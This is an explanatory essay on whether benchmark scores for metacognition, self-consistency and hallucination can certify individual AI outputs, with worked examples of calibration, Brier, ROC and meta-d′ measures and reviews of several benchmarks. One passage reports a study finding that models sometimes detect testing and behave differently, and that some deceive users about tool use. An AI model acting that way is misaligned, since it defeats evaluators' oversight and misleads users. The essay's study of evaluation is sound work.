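# Can Benchmark Scores for Metacognition, Self-Consistency and Hallucination Certify AI Outputs?

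## What would it mean for a benchmark score to certify an output?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts the next word fragment well, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It builds an answer one fragment at a time, usually choosing each with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The same process produces true and false answers, and both read equally well.

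A reader who cannot check an answer needs another reason to rely on it, and developers mostly offer benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers and, usually, a public table that ranks models by score. Scoring requires a *ground truth*, which is the correct answer as known from a source other than the model under test, and a *grader*, which marks each answer right or wrong. The grader can be a person, a short program that looks for a matching string, or a second language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published a guide to evaluations whose defining feature is automatic grading, often by a language model (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

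Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right. Others measure qualities that seem closer to trustworthiness. *Metacognition* means monitoring one's own knowledge and acting on the result. A benchmark for it typically compares how often the model is right with its *confidence*, the probability of being right that the model states or that researchers read from its internals. If the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (1932), an answer of "1931, 95% sure" is penalized more than "1931, but I'd check". *Self-consistency* is how far a model's answers agree when the same question is repeated or reworded; ten answers of 1931 are perfectly consistent, though wrong. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as 1931 supported by an invented newspaper report. A model can avoid hallucinating by *abstaining*, or declining to answer, but then it doesn't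 help with that question.

These tests produce two kinds of score. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and on Scale AI's leaderboard for it, each model outputs a confidence level with each answer. That confidence level is an *output-level score*, a number meant to show how likely one answer is to be right. Scale AI then combines a model's confidence levels into a single calibration error, which it lists beside the model's accuracy. The calibration error is a *model-level score*, averaged over a set of test questions. Leaderboards rank models by model-level scores, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer wants an output-level score.

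### Why "cognitive"?

The vocabulary comes from the study of the human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough attempt to apply it to AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks.) The paper divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, and two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition.

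Their evaluation has three stages. The system first does a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally from private question sets that an outside party has audited. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, and those percentages make up its cognitive profile.

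Metacognition in this scheme covers knowledge of one's own limits, monitoring (which includes calibrated confidence and noticing errors) and control, such as correcting an error once noticed. Neither self-consistency nor hallucination is among the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between runs as noise around the estimate of an ability, to be reported in error bars. That variation is a good part of what matters to a user who sees only one run, and a later DeepMind benchmark measures it directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every repeat and every variant in a family right.

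An article from the University of Sydney (2026) calls applying human tests to machines a category error. It argues that the understanding a person needs to pass the bar exam carries over to legal practice, whereas a model's pass is evidence only about the exam. The taxonomy by Burnell and colleagues partly answers this objection because it concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. It therefore doesn't depend on whether a model understands as a person does. But it doesn't show that a high score on a metacognition test goes with good behaviour elsewhere, which is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that nobody should ascribe such capacities to a model without a theory of how they relate to one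 another.

The DeepMind team writes that cognitive benchmarking "is not a substitute for applied, end-to-end evaluations" and that empirical work is still needed on how the faculties affect practical performance. The team also found existing tests of metacognition insufficient. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the public announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities, including metacognition, where existing tests had the largest gaps.

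### The parts of a certificate

Even with perfect tests, a cognitive profile would make a poor certificate, because a percentile doesn't measure how often a system is wrong. A system could judge its chances of being right better than 99% of adults do, and report them openly, but still get a third of its answers wrong.

A *certificate* is a stated claim about outputs together with the evidence for it. An invented example of such a claim is "Of the answers this model gives to hospital pharmacists' questions about adult doses, in English, at most 3% contradict the national formulary, with 95% certainty." The claim must define what counts as wrong, here contradicting the formulary, and specify a range of inputs, an error rate and a degree of certainty. It doesn't cover inputs outside the specified range, such as a question about a child's dose.

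People tend to leave out the level of certainty, and a high level takes many test questions to reach. A model that gets 100 test questions right in a row may still have an error rate of 3%, since a model with that error rate has about a 5% chance of such a run (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). To support a claim of less than one error in a thousand at the same level of certainty, the model has to get about 3,000 questions right in a row.

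Engineers have long stated reliability as performance without failure under given conditions. After putting 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs, researchers at Princeton University urged the same practice for AI in comments on a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They consider accuracy necessary but insufficient. NIST's invitation to comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

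### From the score to the answer

Before release, an evaluator has a score. Using it to judge a particular answer takes three inferences: from the score to the model's error rate on the test, from that to its error rate in use, and from that to the correctness of one output. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare such steps to the spans of a bridge, an image from the theory of psychological testing. Each step depends on conditions that somebody has to check, and one failed step can invalidate the whole inference even if the others hold.

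**Score to error rate on the test.** Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. Its error rate on those questions is 2%, provided the grader and the answer key are right. With so few errors, grading mistakes matter a good deal, because a grader who misjudges one answer in a hundred makes 10 mistakes, half as many as the model. Answer keys have faults too. ImageNet, for years the standard benchmark in image recognition, gave each picture one official label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of the pictures had several plausible labels.

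People usually want to know the error rate on questions like those in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring this rate from a test score: the model is independent of the test questions (so it wasn't trained on them), the questions are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar ones. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. For 20 errors in 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the error rate runs from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%.

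This first step is harder for metacognition and self-consistency scores, because neither is an error rate. For example, a model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. A hallucination rate is closer to an error rate, but it counts only the kinds of falsehood its graders look for.

**From error rate on the test to error rate in use.** Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, following the original recipe as closely as they could, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Benchmarks were developed to provide rankings. DARPA, the US defense research agency, adopted shared test sets in the late 1980s to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. A certificate needs the error rate itself, which carries over to new data less reliably than the ranking does.

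A benchmark score is a poorer guide to a model's behaviour in use when the test bears little resemblance to that use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), gives three reasons why ordinary safety tests mispredict a model's behaviour after release: the tests cover too few of the things users do, testers choose prompts for being difficult or adversarial, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and act differently. To avoid these problems, the team took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off at a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as their forecast, then measured the real rate after release with the same graders.

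Across 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2). Forecasts of plain wrong answers may be more or less accurate, because these were forecasts of misbehaviour and many of the rates were very low. Still, a developer with access to its own users' conversations is probably as well placed as anyone to make such forecasts, and most evaluators lack such data.

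*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors, 83% when given descriptions in patients' own words, and 64% in back-and-forth conversation. The people using the models reached the right condition only 34% of the time, no better than people without one. The drop from 95% to 64% occurred in what the models wrote, so a more realistic test could have caught it. The drop from 64% to 34% occurred between the model's answer and the person's conclusion, so no certificate for outputs would cover it. Raman and colleagues warn that this split may not generalise.

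*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often did not prove reliably useful. Because these are a collection of documented cases, they show that such gaps occur in several fields but not how common they are.

**Error rate in use to one output.** If the first two spans hold completely and a model is wrong in exactly 2% of cases in use, a service that uses it to give 10,000 answers a day will give about 200 wrong ones (between 170 and 230 on most days, if the errors are independent). The operator can budget for that, hire people to handle complaints, and perhaps buy insurance, but the 2% figure doesn't help anyone find which answers are wrong.

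A 2% error rate over 10,000 questions also doesn't mean that each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. Suppose 9,000 of the questions are routine and the model gets 0.5% of them wrong (45 errors), while the other 1,000 concern drug interactions and it gets 15.5% of them wrong (155 errors). The overall error rate is still 2%, but a pharmacist asking about an interaction faces a risk of roughly one in six. Real benchmark averages hide differences of this sort. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first, which asked about small tables of data, results varied more between questions and less between repeated tries at the same question. On the second, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, models were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Asking again would therefore expose more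 of the errors on the second set.

The average also counts every error the same. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) points out that scoring answers as right or wrong ignores how far off the wrong ones are, so a dose that is off by a rounding error counts the same as one that is ten times too high.

Telling the 200 from the 9,800 requires an output-level score, meaning one that can differ for each answer. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to the end of November 2026, entrants wrote code to produce such scores by predicting whether an AI system had answered each item correctly. The organisers tested the code on responses they had never released. Even a good output-level score certifies an answer only as a member of a group. If 99% of the answers with a score of 0.99 are right, then an answer with that score belongs to a group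 in which one answer in a hundred is wrong. Certifying the individual answer requires checking it against ground truth, which makes the score unnecessary.

A *gate* is a rule that releases a model, or a single output, only if a score passes a threshold. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a score to such a rule as a separate inference, which is valid only if the rule reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair across groups of people and has no harmful effects on the wider system. One such effect is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. A developer who may release a model only if its measured error rate is below 2% has a reason to lower that rate in the easiest way, which may not reduce the number of wrong answers in use.

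## How is metacognition turned into a score?

Most metacognition benchmarks record whether the grader marked each answer right and how confident the model was in it. A formula then reduces these records to one number. The same answers can get a perfect score under one formula and a poor score under another.

### Getting a confidence from a model

The simplest way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or to rate its certainty from 1 to 5, and read the number from its answer. This works with any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. But the numbers are coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

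Another way is to look at the probabilities from which the model builds its text. For each word fragment, or token, the model computes how likely every possible next token is. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read off the probability of the chosen letter. Longer answers need some kind of average, and Cacioli uses the mean logarithm:

(1/L) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

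where L is the number of tokens. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean logarithm is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. This isn't the probability of being right. A true answer that could be worded in five ways gets a low value for each wording, and Cacioli describes the measure as one of fluency.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a method that avoids this problem, known as P(True). After the model answers, the evaluator asks it separately whether that answer is true, and takes the probability it assigns to "true" rather than "false" as its confidence. In the studies they reviewed, confidences from token probabilities generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages did. A related measure, P(IK),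 for "I know", comes from asking the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, treats neither measure as a probability of being right until it has been recalibrated on questions with known answers.

The third source is the model's internal states, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a question. Researchers record these states for many questions whose answers they can grade, then train a small predictor to estimate whether the model's answer will be right. P(IK) began as a trained predictor of roughly this kind, although Moon obtains it by prompting. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model because it requires access to the network. A predictor that works also shows only that the information is somewhere in the network, and the model's own text may not reflect it.

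### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Model A states 80% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on 700 answers, 665 of which are right, and 45% on the other 300, 135 of which are right.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

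ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Both models score a perfect 0, since 800 of 1,000 is 80%, 665 of 700 is 95% and 135 of 300 is 45%. But only a user of model B knows which answers to check first, the 300 in the 45% group.

The grouping can also hide miscalibration. For example, half the answers in a group covering 90% to 100% might have 91% confidence and be right 99% of the time, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time. The group's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so it adds nothing to the error, even though its more confident answers are right less often.

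The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the mean squared distance between confidence p and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Each of model A's right answers costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one costs 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Model B gets 0.1075. A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

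Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (accuracyₖ − overall accuracy)²
- uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

This is exact when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. The name "reliability" is confusing because the term is a penalty for miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 0 on it, as both models do here. Both also have an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, since that term depends only on accuracy. The models differ only in resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between groups. Model A has a single group, so its resolution is 0. Model B's resolution is 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525, so its score is 0.16 − 0.0525 = 0.1075.

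The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between models of different accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time and always says 99% gets a score of 0.0099, less than a tenth of model B's, even though its confidence is as uninformative as model A's. That difference may be appropriate for choosing which model to use, since the 99% model makes far fewer mistakes, but it is misleading as a measure of metacognition. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, makes the same criticism of calibration measures generally, because the same model appears to have better metacognition on easy tasks than on hard ones.

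*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the opposite case, a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. Suppose a model C behaves this way and also gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. Its calibration error is 0.198 and its Brier score is 0.196, both worse than model A's. But discarding its answers with confidence below 100% removes every error.

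### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Model C has perfect discrimination, which is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold, then computes the share of right answers above it (the hit rate) and the share of wrong answers above it (the false-alarm rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

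Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its area is 0.5, the same as for random confidences. Model B has 800 right and 200 wrong answers, which make 160,000 pairs. In 665 × 165 = 109,725 of these pairs, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one has 45%. Another 45,550 pairs tie and count half, so the area is (109,725 + 22,775)/160,000, or about 0.83. Model C's area is 1 because all its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones, and the area depends only on this order. Cacioli measured areas between 0.76 and 0.85 for four small open models on trivia questions.

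Psychologists have an older measure for the same purpose. They call the answer itself the type-1 judgement and the confidence in it the type-2 judgement. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define type-2 d′ (pronounced "d prime") as

type-2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

with confidence split into high and low. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Model B puts high confidence on 83.1% of its right answers and 17.5% of its wrong ones, for a type-2 d′ of about 1.9. The measure still has users. Cognizant AI Lab's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a test that asks a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. A model that is right half the time and says "I know"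 at random will appear to judge itself correctly in half the cases, but its type-2 d′ is 0. Fleming and Lau advise against the measure all the same. It assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which is generally false, and as a result a general tendency towards high confidence can distort it.

The ROC area avoids that assumption, but it also rises when the task gets easier, which is a more serious problem. Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice task can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by luck. How much people can know about their own accuracy therefore depends on how well they do the task, and a fair measure has to account for this.

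Meta-d′ measures metacognition on tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Signal detection theory treats each decision as a noisy reading on a scale, with positive sentences giving higher readings on average. Ordinary d′ is the distance between the two averages. If the model labels 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones as positive, d′ is about 2. An ideal observer would be more confident the further a reading lay from the line dividing the two answers, so for any d′ one can calculate how well its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that researchers actually collected. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ (the M-ratio) is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the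 available evidence when the observer judges its own confidence.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. With 10,000 to 20,000 trials per estimate, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The ROC areas mostly followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9) rather than the M-ratio. In one comparison, Mistral on speech versus writing had a higher M-ratio but a smaller ROC area than DeepSeek on positive versus negative.

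Few people use language models to choose between two options, and Cacioli argues that meta-d′ makes no sense for open questions, where there is no pair of alternatives to tell apart. As a replacement, Cacioli divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. When an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Learning whether model B said 95% or 45% lowers the entropy to 0.50 bits on average, so its confidence removes 31% of the uncertainty. For Cacioli's four models on trivia, confidence removed between 15% and 30%. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose by 17 to 26 percentage points, and the models with more informative confidence gained more. The share of uncertainty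 removed also varied by subject. For Google's Gemma 2, it ranged from 8% on science and technology to 28% on pop culture, so a certificate based on the average would be wrong for both subjects.

The three invented models, each with 800 right answers out of 1,000, compare as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | always 80% | 95% or 45% | 100% if right, 99% if wrong |
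| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1075 | 0.196 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.16 |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Uncertainty removed | 0% | 31% | 100% |

### What a wrong answer should cost

None of these measures requires the model to do anything with its confidence. A benchmark that allows abstention does, provided it charges for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. With a probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

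p − λ(1 − p)

points. This is above 0 when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, so answering pays only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

and makes no difference at exactly that value. A penalty of 4 puts the threshold at 80%, a penalty of 1 at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is 0 and a guess never costs anything.

To get a threshold of t, the benchmark must set the penalty to t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating both the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also puts the penalty in the prompt. Moon uses a newer wording in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, which gives the same threshold.

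With a penalty of 4, model A is exactly at the threshold, and both models score 800 − 4 × 200 = 0 if they answer everything. If model B answers only where it has 95% confidence, it scores 665 − 4 × 35 = 525. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50% and model B's advantage shrinks to 630 points against 600, because most of model A's answers are worth giving when the penalty is small.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty represents only one operating point. Averaging over all operating points leads back to the Brier score. Moon notes that scoring rules of this type are mixtures of threshold scores. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, and t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its average score under Moon's wording is (1 + accuracy − Brier)/2, which is 0.82 for model A and 0.846 for model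 B. The Brier score therefore suits someone who has no idea how much harm a mistake will do. A hospital pharmacist, who has a fairly good idea, would learn more from the score at a single high threshold.

A model should use its confidence this way, but Moon found that small open models barely adjusted their answers to the threshold in the prompt.

### Three benchmarks

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, does without percentages. The battery has 524 items in six tasks, covering learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and "prospective regulation", meaning decisions about whether to seek help before answering. In the first five tasks the model chooses an answer, then has to KEEP or WITHDRAW it and to BET on it or not. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

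P(withdraw, if wrong) − P(withdraw, if right)

If model B withdrew every answer it gave with 45% confidence, it would withdraw 165 of 200 wrong answers and 135 of 800 right ones, for a delta of 82.5% − 16.9%, or about 66 points. With only two levels of confidence, the ROC area equals (1 + delta)/2, so the two measures contain the same information.

Cacioli tested 20 models and sorted them into profiles. Models with "blanket confidence" keep at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong, those with "blanket withdrawal" keep at most 10%, and those with "selective sensitivity" have a delta of at least 15 points. Moving these cut-offs by five points changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) emphasises that the two blanket profiles give no information about which answers are wrong.

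The delta also becomes less precise as models improve, because the number of wrong answers limits its precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on executive function, by far its best, but its accuracy on the 88 items was 97.7%, so that delta is based on only two wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 right, so it has no delta on that task.

The sixth task has its own payoffs: full credit for a correct direct answer, half for a correct answer after a hint, and a quarter for declining. Since an answer after a hint earns at most half, answering directly is the best choice whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of these items directly, which Cacioli takes as evidence that they don't regulate themselves. But they scored 0.91 and 0.84 this way, far more than they could have earned with hints, so answering directly may have been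 good judgement.

The battery's overall score is the plain average of six task scores, four of which measure ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first with 0.943 despite its blanket-confidence profile. Cacioli reports the deltas separately and describes the ranking by delta as largely the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. But the correlation between the two is 0.16, which is closer to no relationship than to an inverse one. Cacioli also cited a similar inversion in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* as support, but withdrew that finding after correcting grading errors.

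*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) measures something different that it also calls metacognition. It gave 35 models 130 cases from medical diagnosis, system troubleshooting, code review, software architecture and statistics, including 100 designed to have no single right answer. Each model first analyses the case alone and states its confidence in five claims. It then revises its analysis using a checklist for identifying its least certain claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions. Finally, it revises again after seeing the views of eight other AI models and a summary of the consensus. The benchmark counts changes at the second step as self-revision and changes at the third as social influence.

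From this, Abtahi and colleagues compute two summary scores. The Medley Metacognition Score combines three tiers:

- *Reflective updating* comes entirely from fixed rules. The heaviest, at 25% each, are whether confidence changes more on claims that the other models dispute more, and whether the changes are selective.
- *Social robustness* gives high marks for moving towards a correct consensus and for resisting a wrong one, and low marks for giving every claim about the same confidence.
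- *Epistemic articulation* covers how well the model explains itself, for instance whether it restates opposing views fairly. Language models judge much of it, but 15% is the overlap of three-word sequences with the other models' text.

The score is the geometric mean of the tiers (the cube root of their product), multiplied by a factor between 0.85 and 1 that is higher when the tiers are close together. The other summary, the Medley Ability Score, is the plain average of monitoring, control, evaluation and self-regulation, which all come from the model judges' ratings.

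Hardly any of this measures whether confidence tracks correctness. The only component taken from the classical measures is the change in Brier score, which makes up 10% of the first tier. In the 100 ambiguous cases, which have no right answer, it compares the model's confidence with the consensus of 28 other models. Abtahi and colleagues state that they measure the quality of belief revision, not the accuracy of confidence. A high score may well be a good sign in a model that has to work with others, but it can't support a claim about error rates.

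FINAL Bench, from the Seoul company VIDRAFT, scores long answers to difficult tasks that contain hidden traps. Three language models grade each answer on five axes: process quality (15% of the total), metacognitive accuracy (20%), error recovery (25%), integration depth (20%) and final correctness (20%). "Metacognitive accuracy" here means admitting possible error in words, and "error recovery" means finding and fixing the error. Each tested model does the tasks twice, once with a single response and once with a prompt to criticise and revise its first attempt. VIDRAFT advertises 100 tasks and 1,800 evaluations, but its published figures cover nine models on 30 tasks.

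The self-review raised the models' average metacognition score by 14.05 points out of 100. Error recovery accounted for 13.32 of those points. Final correctness contributed less than 1% of the gain, so the judges rated the answers as barely more correct.

### What the weights do

Any composite score sets an exchange rate between its parts. With FINAL Bench's weights, 10 more points on error recovery make up for 12.5 fewer on final correctness. Nothing in the theory of metacognition fixes that rate, and a modest change to it can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models, P, which reviews its own work eloquently, and Q, which is usually right and says little about its doubts:

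| Axis | FINAL Bench weight | Other weight | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process quality | 15% | 15% | 80 | 70 |
| Metacognitive accuracy | 20% | 15% | 80 | 60 |
| Error recovery | 25% | 15% | 80 | 55 |
| Integration depth | 20% | 15% | 70 | 70 |
| Final correctness | 20% | 40% | 55 | 95 |
| **Total, FINAL Bench weights** | | | **73.0** | **69.3** |
| **Total, other weights** | | | **68.5** | **76.3** |

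Under the published weights, P scores almost four points higher than Q, but when correctness makes up 40% of the total, Q scores almost eight points higher than P. If the other four axes keep their proportions, Q overtakes P when the weight on correctness reaches about 27%. Someone who needs right answers would readily choose Q, even though the published total ranks P higher.

MEDLEY-BENCH shows the effect with real models. GPT-5.4 ranks 13th on the Metacognition Score but 5th on the Ability Score, which leaves out reflective updating, the model's weakest tier. Although each tier makes up a third of the Metacognition Score, tiers on which models differ more have more influence on the ranking. Among the 34 models that completed every case, scores span about 10 points for reflective updating, about 9 for social robustness and 36 for epistemic articulation. The ranking therefore depends mostly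 on how well the models explain themselves, as judged largely by other language models.

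## Do models know when they are wrong, and do they act on it?

A model can score well on discrimination without any information about itself. Most people would guess that a language model is more likely to know when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened than who supervised its painters. A model that guesses the same way will tend to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The guess fails when a model has an unusual gap in its knowledge, for instance because its developer filtered medical text out of the training data. To notice such a gap, the model needs a signal about what it knows, and that signal protects people only if the model, or whoever runs it, acts on it.

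### Knowledge of oneself or of the question?

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, examined whether a model can judge its own ability to answer a specific question before trying it. They tested 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six question sets covered general facts, academic knowledge, law, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. For each question, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly, yes or no. In the general-facts set, for example, they removed the Wikipedia passage containing the answer and asked whether the model could answer without it.

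Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should do better on such questions, provided both assess their own abilities accurately. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 if the difference in confidence is unrelated to the difference in performance. The average was 0.037 on general facts and 0.025 on the harder mathematics set. Even these small values came mostly from pairs in which one model was better overall. A strong model that usually says yes and a weak one that usually says no will appear to assess their relative abilities accurately, even if neither judges individual questions well. Among pairs with similar accuracy on general facts, the correlation disappeared.

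It remained only on the easier mathematics set, where it averaged 0.072. There, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, often solved the problem when they were supposed to be judging whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count that as self-knowledge. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, since trying a problem is a good way to find out whether one can solve it.

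The models did tend to judge the same questions as hard. On general facts, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their yes-or-no judgements, and they differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Their shared judgement of difficulty correlated at 0.59 with the questions' actual difficulty for the models. But much of that correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. On the questions that divided the models, the correlation fell to 0.23, and for law and the easier mathematics set it was about zero.

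As a result, the average judgement of all the models often predicted a model's correctness better than the model's own judgement did. Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses as a confidence score. The average did better in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on general facts, the ROC area was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for the model's own judgement. A simple program that looked for words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the reasoning behind the judgement also did better than the judgement on three of the six sets, apparently because the reasoning contained information that the yes or no left out.

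A single yes or no, given before any attempt, is a coarse measure of confidence. Most metacognition benchmarks ask for confidence after the answer, when the model has more information. A score based on a sense of difficulty that models share can still help assess individual outputs, because harder questions produce more errors, but it won't identify the errors peculiar to one model.

### Training a model to predict itself

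Models may be able to learn to predict their own accuracy, even if they don't report it well by default. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict how much probability they would give to the right option on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training it was 0.73, but part of the gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers then read the confidence from a small predictor attached to the network.

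They went on to ask what the predictor had learned. One candidate was how concentrated the model's probabilities were:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. In a competent model, concentration and accuracy usually go together. They come apart when the model is firmly wrong. If it puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its concentration is 0.88.

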